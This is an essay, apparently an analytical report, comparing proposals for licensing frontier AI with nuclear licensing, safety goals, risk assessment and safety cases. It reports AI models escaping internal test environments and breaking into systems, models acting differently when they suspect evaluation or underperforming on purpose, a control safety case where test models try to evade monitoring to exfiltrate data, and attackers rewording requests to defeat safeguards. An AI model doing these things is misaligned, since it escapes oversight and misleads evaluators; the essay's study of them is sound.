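In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues proposed that developers assess each model's dangerous abilities, let outside experts examine it, match the conditions of release to the risk, and keep monitoring the model afterwards. A regulator could enforce these standards by punishing breaches, but if one breach could cause a catastrophe, the punishment would come too late. Requiring a licence lets the regulator step in first. They distinguished a licence to release a model from a licence to develop one. A development licence would matter if someone could steal the model before its release. They thought licensing was justified only for the activities with the highest risk, where other methods looked inadequate.

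*Certified Safe* (2024) outlines what a full approval scheme might involve, based on the Federal Aviation Administration's process for certifying new types of aircraft. The scheme would apply to any model that a company plans to train with more than a set amount of computing power. The company would first apply for a training authorization by describing the model, giving a timetable, estimating how the model's abilities should grow during training, and showing that the agreed safety and security measures were in place. During training, the regulator would monitor the process and write a list of requirements for release, called the certification basis, and the company would plan an experiment to meet each one. After training, the company would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a "deployment card" with the legal conditions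 for using it.

The estimates of ability are a clever part of the scheme because the regulator could compare them with the model's measured abilities at intervals during training. A model that far exceeded its forecast would be a warning that the company did not understand what it was building. The timing of the requirements is a weakness, since a company would not know exactly what it had to prove until it had spent part of its budget. This is a mild version of what happened at Shoreham. Writing the list of requirements earlier would be fairer to the company, but nobody can yet confidently predict what a new model will be able to do.

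*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* compares approval to train a model with the permission that governments require for rocket launches and some biological experiments. A refusal need not be final. If a model fails, the paper suggests, the regulator could tell its developer to run more tests, add safeguards or train the model further on different data.

The regulator's deadline also matters, as does what happens if the regulator misses it. *Certified Safe* recounts that more than 100 Americans died in 1937 after taking a medicine that contained a poison used as antifreeze. The next year, Congress required drug companies to submit evidence of safety, but gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to refuse a drug. If the agency did nothing, the company could start selling. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mainly in other countries, Congress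 lengthened the period to 180 days and required the agency to approve each drug explicitly. An AI regulator with a few dozen staff would often run out of time, so a law that treated a missed deadline as approval would let through models that nobody had examined.

### Models that stay inside the company

By 2026, before the public had heard of their newest models, developers were using them as agents to write software and run experiments on the company's own computers. A rule that takes effect on release doesn't cover this use. Such a rule makes sense only if a model is harmless until customers can use it, which was a reasonable simplification when models could only answer questions.

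Such a model can do harm without ever going on sale. Over the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies got out of internal test environments and in some cases broke into real computer systems (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). A thief could also steal the model, or the company might use it to make money itself. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of a developer that uses a powerful model to profit on the financial markets.

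A strict release rule could make this worse. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI believe that their companies' strongest internal models can no longer be safely released. If the law required approval only for release, a company could use such a model internally to build the next one without going to the regulator. This would prevent some misuse, but outsiders would know least about the most capable systems.

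Existing laws only partly cover internal use. California's law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so developers don't have to publish the report required at deployment for models they keep to themselves. The law does require large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU AI Act's duties apply to companies that place a model on the European market, and its preamble makes an exception for some purely internal uses.

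Nuclear law has no such gap, because a reactor needs a licence to run whether or not it sells electricity. Even a university running a small research reactor needs one. The NRC has also approved reactors in steps, often letting a new plant run at up to 5 per cent of full power before allowing more. Anthropic has voluntarily done something similar. According to Amodei, whom Johnson quotes, the company limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

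Turning this into a legal requirement would be awkward, because developers have to run a model to train and test it. A regulator would need to say where testing ends and use begins, perhaps when a model first does ordinary work for staff or first gets access to systems outside its test environment. It would also struggle to tell when a company had crossed that line. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned deployment, including inside the company, as the first of five challenges to its own scheme.

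### Who would need permission

Most laws on frontier AI apply above a threshold of computing power used in training. Engineers estimate the number of arithmetic operations in a training run by multiplying the number of parameters (weights) in the model by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data, and then by six. The EU sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations and California at 10²⁶, ten times as many. California reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

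Ball, who proposed the scheme for private certifiers, and Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, think lawmakers should mostly stop using the model to decide what a law covers. Their sample law would instead cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI. Their main evidence is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024, shortly before the governor vetoed California's SB 1047. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason at length before answering, and it did better the longer it reasoned. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, but would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

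It is also unclear which operations count. Developers often use one model to write training data for another, and legislators have to decide whether that work counts toward the second model's total. They also have to decide how to treat failed training runs and models that go on learning after release. A company close to the threshold would argue for whichever answer kept it below. Legislators could instead regulate models that have dangerous abilities, but then a company could escape regulation by not looking for them.

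The tests can give different results, as two hypothetical companies show. The first is a large developer that spends $5 billion a year on AI research, earns $8 billion and has trained huge models before. It is now training a compact reasoning model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The second is a young company that spends $600 million a year and earns $100 million. It is training a model with 500 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

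| Test | Large developer's compact model | Young company's large model |
|---|---|---|
| EU: more than 10²⁵ operations | Covered | Covered |
| California: more than 10²⁶ operations | Not covered | Covered |
| California's heavier duties: also more than $500 million in revenue | Not covered | Not covered |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan: company spends more than $1 billion a year | Covered | Not covered |

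The compact model may well be the more dangerous of the two, particularly if its owner lets it reason for hours or runs hundreds of copies together. California's threshold doesn't cover it. The spending test covers its owner but not the young company, whose model might be just as capable as its rivals' and whose safety team is probably smaller. The EU's threshold covers both models, but it also covers many others. The research group Epoch AI had already counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations by mid-2025.

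A law could cover any company that meets either test, and Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for such combinations. They argue that if a company split its spending among subsidiaries to avoid the law, the rules that courts and bank regulators already use to treat businesses under common control as one would apply. They add that the split would be easy to notice because only a handful of companies are at the frontier.

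Their case about whom to supervise is persuasive, because some of the dangers they describe belong to no single model, such as a saboteur on the staff or the theft of a secret training method. But a company is too broad a target for permission, because a regulator has to approve or refuse a particular act. A nuclear licence names both the company and the plant, and the owner cannot transfer it to another company without the NRC's consent. For AI, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a covered company disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability, whether it calls the result a new model, an update or a new method of training. A legislature could use the same definition to decide when a company needs permission.

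### Amodei's waiting period

On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law for American developers. He still considers a halt to AI development both infeasible and undesirable, but wants the companies to slow down enough to build it safely. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, summarises the five parts of the plan, which would cover only companies at or near the frontier:

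- a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use one internally
- compulsory testing by the government or licensed outsiders, with a power to block both release and internal training
- outside evaluators who work inside the laboratories with much the same access as employees
- a wait before a significantly more capable model may help to improve the next one
- thresholds of capability that a company may not pass unless its safety and security have improved to match

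The wait would last 60 to 90 days, according to VandeHei and Allen. It is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster than people can follow. A model with a hidden flaw could pass the flaw on to its successor, or write the software meant to detect it. The wait would give people time to examine each model before it started work on the next.

Anthropic has begun a weaker version of this on its own. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Safety and security work is exempt, which is sensible but leaves a loophole, since an experiment on how a model learns can serve both safety and capability research. Anthropic also delayed the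 first stage of training its next models from November to January to improve their security and alignment. Parekh notes that Amodei calls such steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

A waiting period is weaker than a licence because it ends whether or not the testers are satisfied. It would work best if they could extend it, which the second and fifth parts of Amodei's plan would in effect allow. Amodei considered slowing the industry either by limiting the computing power that companies may use for research or by blocking the training and use of models whose safeguards lag behind. Johnson writes that Amodei prefers the second approach, because a company can then move faster by making its models safer. Amodei suggested that Congress could let CAISSI decide when a pause is necessary. CAISSI would have to measure when one model is "significantly" more capable than another, with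 a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent director.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, dismissed the plan as regulatory capture. VandeHei and Allen quote him as objecting that the rules would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use. In September he had argued that product liability, rather than a system of approvals, should discipline AI companies, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. David Karpf, a critic of the industry, had a similar suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

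Sacks is right that assessments and audits have fixed costs, but a business that adapts a small model would be far from the frontier and so outside the plan. The waiting period would hurt the leaders most, because a company a generation behind has no unusually strong model to hold back and can catch up while the leader waits. Amodei also rejects two favours that industries seeking protection usually want. He says, in passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that states should mostly remain free to pass stricter laws, and that a company that obeys the federal rules should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness.

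The charge is stronger against the thresholds. If regulators based them on what Anthropic already does, a newcomer would have to copy Anthropic's security and testing before it could compete. Amodei says the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, with its own models doing much of the work, and few new companies could match that. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day the essay came out. Investors evidently did not expect the plan to hurt the company much, although they may have doubted that Congress would pass it. The answer to Karpf's question is that the regulator should write the thresholds and the companies should comment on them like anybody else.

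### Delay, and what licensing did to nuclear costs

The need for permission alone cannot explain the steep rise in American nuclear construction costs that opponents of licensing often cite. Those costs rose from the late 1960s onwards, while regulators kept adding requirements. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, compared the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, all of which licensed their reactors. Costs rose much more slowly in several of the other countries than in the United States, and in South Korea they fell.

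That study used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if the plant had been built in a night. Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler objected that this hides the cost of delay, since a half-built reactor earns nothing while its owner pays interest. They also doubted the Korean figures, which nobody outside the industry had checked. Both criticisms are fair, but they do not make American costs look typical.

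*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere, examines American construction costs in more detail. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as supervising labour, rather than from the reactor's hardware. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. On recent projects, workers completed as little as a thirteenth of what the industry had expected. Safety rules can also add to soft costs, for instance when a requirement introduced halfway through construction leaves crews waiting for revised drawings. The study therefore suggests that licensing is one of several causes of rising costs.

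The Vogtle plant in Georgia is a similar case. Its owners applied for a combined licence for two new reactors in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. They expected to spend about $14 billion and to finish in 2016 and 2017. The reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024 and cost more than $30 billion. The NRC caused some of the early trouble by rejecting the first design of the building that shields the reactor from an aircraft crash. But most of the delay came after the licence, from an unfinished design, badly made components and the bankruptcy of Westinghouse, the reactor's supplier. Two reactors of the same design in South Carolina got their licence a few weeks after Vogtle, and their owners abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion.

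Licensing can still be expensive. NuScale, an American company with a new small reactor design, said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours preparing its application for design approval, which the NRC took about three and a half years to review. NuScale's first customers cancelled their project in 2023, after the expected price of its electricity had risen by about half. The approval process alone did not end the project, but only a company with wealthy backers could have afforded it.

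Delay would affect AI developers differently. A company can use its chips to serve customers while it waits for approval, whereas a half-built reactor can't be used at all. But a reactor can run for sixty years after a slow review, while a frontier model may be out of date within a year. A review lasting three and a half years would span several generations of models. For a model that would lead the field for six months, even a 90-day review would take up half that time. The American nuclear record is therefore weaker evidence against licensing than critics suppose, but slow reviews would be a bigger problem for AI than they were for nuclear power.

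A regulator could limit the delay by starting its review before training ends, so that its staff already know the model when the company applies to release it. It could also borrow the NRC's rule on modifications and let developers make small updates without asking for approval. It should be most careful to avoid changing requirements after developers have spent their money, which did so much damage to American nuclear construction. A developer that starts a training run under one set of rules should normally be able to finish under those rules, unless new dangers are discovered.

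Anthropic could pay for an application as expensive as NuScale's, but a start-up with $600 million could not. Offering free testing and publishing the tests in advance would help. Exempting young companies altogether would be a mistake, because a model's ability to help with a cyberattack does not depend on its owner's revenue.

### Open weights and foreign developers

Nobody can recall published weights, so permission to publish them is the regulator's last real decision about a model. It ought to be separate from permission to offer the model online, because the company can still add safeguards to an online model or withdraw it. Before allowing publication, the regulator would also have to judge how dangerous the model could be if an attacker removed its safeguards and gave it extra training in a dangerous subject.

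Many researchers and small firms depend on open models, which they can study and adapt without a supplier's consent. A costly approval process could end much of that work, because companies earn little from giving away their weights and so would have less reason to pay for an application. Requiring approval only for the most capable models would exempt most publishers. But models well behind the frontier are also improving, and may eventually be able to help someone make a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. Restricting who may possess such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without wide international agreement, so they put more hope in protecting hospitals, power grids and other essential services against attack.

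Foreign developers pose a similar problem. A regulator can demand approval from any company that wants to sell in its country, as drug and aircraft regulators do, but it cannot stop a company abroad from training a model or keep out a file that anyone can download. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that only developers who accept oversight should be able to get enough advanced chips for a frontier training run. That might work as long as a few companies in friendly countries make all the best chips.

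Opponents of a slowdown also worry that it would let China catch up. According to Parekh, Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. A 90-day wait would use up a quarter to a half of that lead if all progress stopped. Researchers could keep working with their older models, so the loss would be smaller, but waits after every large advance would add up. Amodei proposes tightening export controls on chips so that China slows down as well. This would protect the American lead during a wait only while the controls held, and Chinese companies have strong reasons to evade them.

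## Showing that a system is safe enough

A regulator that can refuse permission needs criteria for granting it. No reactor or useful AI model is free of risk, so someone must decide how much risk is acceptable, and the developer must then show that its system stays within that limit. Nuclear regulators began with engineering rules and later added numerical goals and written arguments, partly because each method missed some risks.

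### The American safety goals

American law requires "adequate protection" of the public from nuclear plants, and Congress left the regulator to decide what that means. For two decades the regulator set no numerical standard for it. Engineers imagined certain severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them and checked that the plant would still protect people nearby.

That changed after Three Mile Island, as the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* recounts. In 1980 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts who review the NRC's work, proposed trial numerical limits. One was based on a comparison with coal-fired plants, whose pollution killed an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, the output of a large reactor over about fifteen months. The committee suggested that a nuclear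 plant should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output and aim for fewer than two. It described choosing such limits as mainly a social and political task.

In 1986 the NRC settled on a different comparison. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of sudden death that people living nearby already face from other accidents, and the plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to their risk of dying from cancer. These additions are too small to measure directly, so the NRC uses two benchmarks that engineers can calculate from a plant's design. Serious core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for a year). A large early release, in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before the people nearby have left, should happen less than once in 100,000 reactor-years. According to EPRI,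 the American power industry's research institute, the core damage benchmark stands in for the cancer goal and the early release benchmark for the sudden death goal.

If the more than 90 American reactors only just met the first benchmark, one would suffer core damage about once a century. The worldwide rate has been higher. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed or badly damaged five cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or one per 4,000. Five is too few for a precise estimate, and operators made improvements after each accident, but the record gives no reason to think that the calculations overestimate the risk.

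Neither benchmark is a condition of a licence. In the 1990 decision that endorsed the core damage figure (*SECY-89-102*, Chilk 1990), the commissioners explained that they had wanted to define an acceptable level of risk partly to help the public understand the rules better. But they thought the calculations too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. The NRC mainly uses the goals to judge whether its rules are strict enough, and the benchmarks to judge proposed changes to a plant. If a plant's calculated risk is above either benchmark, the NRC expects the owner to propose only changes that reduce the risk or leave it the same.

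The NRC also struggled to define the harm it wanted to prevent. Its 1986 policy included a guideline that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, without specifying how large. The staff spent several years trying to define the term but gave up in 1993, because they found that any version would be far stricter than the health goals it was supposed to represent. Those health goals cover only deaths, not the loss of land. More than 150,000 people had to leave their homes after the Fukushima accident, yet the radiation killed few if any of them. The NRC's staff considered a goal for contaminated land in 2000 and an economic one in 2012, but the commissioners adopted neither. An AI regulator that defined catastrophe by the number of deaths would similarly overlook an attack that stopped a country's payment system for a month.

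### The British duty to keep reducing risk

British operators must keep reducing risk "so far as is reasonably practicable" even after they have met a limit. Engineers call this standard ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". An operator may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, a test that comes from a 1949 court case about a miner killed by a collapsing roadway.

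ONR, the British nuclear regulator, combines this duty with an upper level and a much lower objective for the risk of accidents. For accidents that would kill 100 or more people, its assessment principles set the upper level at 1 in 100,000 a year for a whole site and the objective at 1 in 10 million. For the risk of death to any one person living outside the site, the figures are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. A new plant should at least meet the upper level, and most of the argument is about risks between that level and the objective. Below the objective, inspectors will not normally press for further reductions in risk, although the operator must still take any reasonably practicable precaution.

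Suppose a new valve would reduce the yearly chance of an accident that kills 100 people by 1 in 100,000, and the plant will run for another 40 years. On average the valve would save 100 × 0.00001 × 40 = 0.04 lives. British officials value the prevention of one death at roughly £2 million, so the benefit is worth about £80,000. If the valve cost £300,000, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But British safety officials have suggested that, where the risk to the public is high, a precaution is reasonable at up to ten times its benefit, and on that basis the operator would have to buy the valve.

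American radiation rules contain a similar duty, which the NRC now wants to abolish. For about 50 years, plants and hospitals have had to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA, as well as below fixed limits. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, reports that the NRC would keep the limits but replace ALARA with a list of precautions that become stricter as workers' doses approach the limits. Nieh, the NRC's chairman, says this removes ambiguity. Justin Friedman, a nuclear consultant, told Fortune (2026) that ALARA had given the industry a "moving target". Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists warned that parts of the proposal could raise permissible doses in some cases.

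Friedman's complaint is fair, since a company that has met one demand cannot know whether the next inspector will make another. But the limits rest on the assumption that every dose carries a risk proportional to its size, and the NRC would keep that assumption, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). If that assumption is right, a dose just under the limit is still worth reducing when that is cheap. The same applies to an AI model that barely passes a test. Under a fixed limit its developer can stop work, but under the British duty the developer would have to add any further safeguard that was cheap and effective.

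### Multiplying small probabilities

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the frequency of reactor accidents that are too rare to measure by observation, such as those expected once in 10,000 years. They break an accident into a chain of smaller failures, estimate how often each one happens and combine the results.

Suppose a fault at a plant, such as the loss of outside power, occurs 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. Two safeguards protect the core, and each fails 1 time in 100 when needed. An accident happens only if the fault occurs and both safeguards fail. If the safeguards fail independently, the frequency is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 accidents a year, or one in 100,000 years.

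Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a flood or a mistake that the same technician makes on both machines. The chance of a shared failure is a tenth of 0.01, or 0.001. Each safeguard also fails from a separate cause with a probability of 0.009, so the chance that both do so at once is 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The total chance that both fail is 0.001081. With 0.1 faults a year, that gives about 0.00011 accidents a year, eleven times the first answer.

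| Safeguards | Chance that all fail when needed | Accidents per year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, independent | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 100,000 years |
| Two, a tenth of failures shared | 0.00108 | 0.00011 | about 9,250 years |
| Three, independent | 0.000001 | 0.0000001 | 10 million years |
| Three, a tenth of failures shared by all | 0.00100 | 0.00010 | about 10,000 years |

Adding a third safeguard of the same kind makes the plant look a hundred times safer if the engineer assumes that the safeguards fail independently. But it adds almost no safety if a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables all three. The owner would do better to spend the money on removing that shared cause, for example by putting one of the machines on higher ground.

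The method works because each safeguard's failure rate is high enough to measure. A safeguard that has worked in 300 trials out of 300 probably fails no more than 1 time in 100, by a statistical rule of thumb that divides three by the number of faultless trials. Showing directly that two safeguards fail together no more than 1 time in 10,000 would take about 30,000 faultless trials. Multiplying their separate failure rates avoids that testing but assumes that the safeguards fail independently, which trials of each one alone do not test.

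Real assessments contain thousands of such chains, and their results depend heavily on the analyst. An older critique by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, compared Watts Bar and Sequoyah, two Tennessee plants with the same reactor design and owner. The first calculations put an accident at Watts Bar at about 13 times as likely as one at Sequoyah. After some recalculation, the ratio fell to two. The NRC's own advisers wrote in 1987 of a "fundamental inability to accurately predict and calculate precise values of risk". They added that the calculations mostly describe a plant's design and reflect little of how well people run it. For example, it is hard to account for operators sleeping on duty, as the NRC found at Peach Bottom that year.

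The NRC still kept the method because it is good at finding weak points, even when the total risk estimate is doubtful. An assessment might show that half the calculated risk comes from one pump room, and that finding can be correct even if the total is far off. A 1995 NRC notice says risk assessment has helped inspectors decide where to spend their time. Risk assessment has since become more central to licensing. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* describes Part 53, the licensing route that the NRC completed in March 2026, as built around probabilistic methods.

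### Defence in depth

Nuclear engineers use several layers of protection, an approach called defence in depth, because they do not trust the multiplication enough to rely on one very good safeguard. In a conventional reactor, sealed metal tubes hold the fuel, a steel cooling system encloses the tubes, and a containment building encloses the cooling system. Emergency plans and, for many plants, a site away from cities provide further protection. The NRC treats defence in depth as a way of coping with uncertainty. If the engineers have overlooked one route to an accident, a later layer may still stop it. Part 53 requires defence in depth alongside its measures of total risk, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026).

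Prevention and containment need separate attention. The NRC's advisers recommended that containment should hold in at least nine out of ten core accidents, so that a designer could not make up for a weak containment building by claiming the core would almost never melt. At Three Mile Island, about half the core melted, but the building kept in nearly all the radioactive material. At Fukushima, the layers of protection were less independent than they looked. The tsunami disabled nearly all of the plant's many emergency generators, or the switchgear they needed, within minutes.

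AI developers also use layers of protection. A company can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, run a second program that screens questions and answers, and watch accounts for suspicious behaviour. The table above shows what to ask about these layers. If the screening program is a smaller version of the model it guards, wording that tricks one may well trick the other. If a thief copies the weights, the layers that run on the company's servers don't protect the stolen copy. A layer that works on a different principle, such as a physical limit on what a test computer can connect to, adds more protection. The designers of Hinkley Point similarly added a backup that doesn't use computers.

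A regulator could ask developers to test the layers together as well as one by one. Three filters that each stop 99 per cent of attacks would let through one attack in a million if they failed independently. If a test of the whole system shows that one attack in 2,000 gets through, most of the failures have a common cause, and the company can look for it.

### Claim, argument and evidence

In Britain, safety cases bring together the calculations, tests and engineering for nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and much of the military. A safety case contains claims, evidence and argument. Each claim states something that must be true for the installation to be safe enough. The evidence includes test records, calculations and surveys. The argument, which test reports alone don't provide, explains why the evidence supports the claim.

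Suppose an operator claims that its emergency power supply will work when the grid fails. It argues that either of its two generators can run the cooling pumps alone, and that nothing is likely to stop both, because they come from different makers and stand in different buildings above the highest expected flood. Its evidence is ten years of monthly starting tests, a flood survey and a fire analysis. A reviewer who follows the argument may ask where the fuel comes from and discover that both generators draw on the same tank, which the test records alone would not reveal.

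In Britain, the operator's staff write or commission each safety case, and colleagues outside the project check it. A nuclear safety committee with some outside members also considers the most important cases. The regulator, ONR, then examines in depth the parts that deal with the greatest hazards, rather than repeating every calculation. The operator must keep the case up to date and usually reviews all of it every ten years.

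In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to general-purpose models. They add scope and objectives to the argument and evidence, so a case has four parts. The scope describes the model, its safeguards and who may use it, and lists the changes that would require a new case. The objectives define "safe enough". As with a reactor, the burden of proof is on the developer.

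Their illustration is a model that anyone with a free account can use. The developer aims to show that the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is less than 1 in 10 million a year. It argues that the model lacks the ability to do this. It divides the danger into kinds, sets a limit on ability for each, and shows that the model stays below every limit. The evidence includes test results, advice from experts who helped set the limits, and a report from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave. The developer also adds a margin for a year of better prompting and software tools, and for further training with more than 10 per cent of the computing power used in pre-training, the first and main stage of training. Once improvements use up the margin, the developer has to write a new case.

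Companies already publish safety frameworks, and a company can show that it followed its framework by producing the test results. A safety case would also have to explain why a model that stays within the framework's limits is safe enough.

Buhl and colleagues describe four kinds of argument that a developer might use.

- Inability: the model could not cause the harm even if it tried.
- Control: the model might try, but monitoring and restrictions would stop it.
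- Trustworthiness: the model could cause the harm but reliably won't.
- Deference: other AI systems, which people have reason to trust, have judged the model safe.

In 2024 they expected early safety cases to rely on inability, and thought developers could already make reasonable inability arguments. They also expected these arguments to stop working as models improved. By 2026 that had begun to happen in cybersecurity, where Anthropic treated its own best models as dangerous. A company that treats its models as dangerous has to argue from control or trustworthiness, and the methods for doing so are much less mature.

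Tomek Korbak and colleagues showed what such an argument might look like in *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025). Their example is a model used inside the company that developed it, which must not smuggle out secret data. A team of testers builds versions of the model that try to do so, and measures how often the company's monitoring catches them. The case depends on three further claims: that the testers' versions were as good at evading detection as the real model could be, that the monitoring works as well in daily use as in the test, and that the company estimated the real rate cautiously from the test results. The first claim is the most doubtful, since the testers may be less inventive than the model.

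Safety cases for AI are still mostly sketches. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, found little published work that applied safety cases to AI in safety-critical industries, and both examples they cited concerned imaginary systems. There is also little evidence on how well safety cases work in any field. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this, though they note that most practitioners think safety cases are effective. Their effect would be hard to test by experiment, because severe accidents are rare with or without a safety case.

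### Affirmative safety and proposed limits for AI

The principle that AI developers should have to demonstrate safety is called affirmative safety. Hatz traces it to a 2024 paper by Akash Wasil, Joshua Clymer and colleagues, who took it from nuclear regulation. They proposed that a regulator set limits for certain large-scale risks and that developers show they stay below those limits. The evidence would cover how the model behaves, what researchers can learn from its internal workings, and how the developer trained it. The developer would also have to show that it could keep the model secure and respond to an emergency.

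The most direct form the limit could take is a probability of a stated amount of harm, like the figure in Buhl's illustration. That figure happens to match the probability in ONR's lower objective, although ONR's covers accidents with 100 deaths and Buhl's covers those with 1,000. As reactor regulators know well, a limit per model has the weakness that total risk grows with the number of models in use. If 50 models each just met the limit, the combined chance of such an accident would be about 1 in 200,000 a year.

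A second form compares the system with something familiar. A developer of driverless cars, for example, may have to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Comparison works less well when the reference point moves. If each company only has to show that its new model is at most slightly more dangerous than its rivals' latest, the risk can rise year after year without any company failing the test.

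The third form is a limit on what a model can do. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, recommended that companies decide what level of risk is acceptable, use it to help set limits on ability, and rely mainly on those limits in everyday decisions. A company can test whether a model helps novices complete the steps of a laboratory procedure, but not how many people will die as a result, because that depends on how many people want to use a pathogen and how many of them are competent. Simeon Campos and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, suggested in 2025 that companies pair each sign of danger with a safeguard. For example, if a model reaches a certain score on hacking tasks, the company's protection against theft must already meet a certain standard.

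Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Heidy Khlaaf, who co-wrote the AI Now Institute's report on nuclear power, and Sarah Myers West argued in 2025 that AI companies and safety organisations had taken over this decision because there were no public limits, and had used the idea of an arms race to justify accepting more risk. Nuclear history supports their main point. A public agency proposed its safety goals openly, tried them out for two years and then adopted them. But experts and industry representatives supplied most of the proposals, so a public process does not guarantee that the wider public takes part.

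### Why the numbers are hard to produce for AI

Reactor engineers know how often a pump fails because thousands of pumps have run for decades and operators have recorded the failures. Frontier AI has few such records, and most concern models that companies have since replaced. A developer who relied on testing instead would need about 30 million faultless tests, all resembling what real users will do, to show directly that the chance of disaster is below 1 in 10 million per use. Developers also can't yet break the danger into independent parts and multiply their probabilities, because nobody has a reliable list of the parts.

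Deliberate misuse makes matters worse because, unlike a pump, a safeguard fails more often when someone is trying to make it fail. Suppose a safeguard blocks 99 per cent of harmful requests and an attacker keeps rewording one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent after 100 tries and more than 99 per cent after 500. The attacker can then publish the successful wording, so others can use it and the failure becomes routine. The NRC deals with saboteurs at nuclear plants mainly by specifying an attack that the guards must be able to defeat, instead of estimating how often attacks will occur. An AI regulator could similarly require safeguards to withstand an attacker with, say, a week to try, a modest budget and no inside knowledge.

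The system also changes after the tests. A developer may update the model, connect it to new tools or let it work for longer on each problem, and customers find uses that nobody tested. A reactor also changes as it ages, but slowly, and its operator controls the modifications. The margins in Buhl's illustration are meant to cover improvements made after testing, but they depend on a forecast of how much a model will improve in a year, and the industry has often been surprised by the size of the improvement.

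Finally, a model may behave differently when it suspects that it is being tested. In December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, AISI reported that some recent models often consider whether they are being evaluated. A model that recognises a test may still behave exactly as it otherwise would, but a tester can no longer assume so. If the model recognised every test, even many good results give a regulator little evidence of how it will behave in use. Emissions tests on Volkswagen's cars had the same problem, because the cars' software detected when they were being tested.

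This problem most weakens arguments from trustworthiness, which depend on behaviour in tests being typical. It also weakens inability arguments if a model deliberately does badly on tests. Control arguments hold up best because testers assume from the start that the model is hostile, but the testers still need to know how capable it is. Developers can make tests more realistic, compare them with records of ordinary use, and study the model's internal workings for signs that it suspects a test. Each method helps, but none is yet reliable enough to support a figure such as 1 in 10 million.

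### A defined use or a general argument

Khlaaf and other engineers from safety-critical industries think the difficulty comes from assessing a model without saying what it is for. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Khlaaf proposed defining an "operational design domain", a term borrowed from driverless cars for the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. Engineers can then carry out a hazard analysis, in which they list what could go wrong in those conditions, trace the causes and consequences, and decide which precautions are needed.

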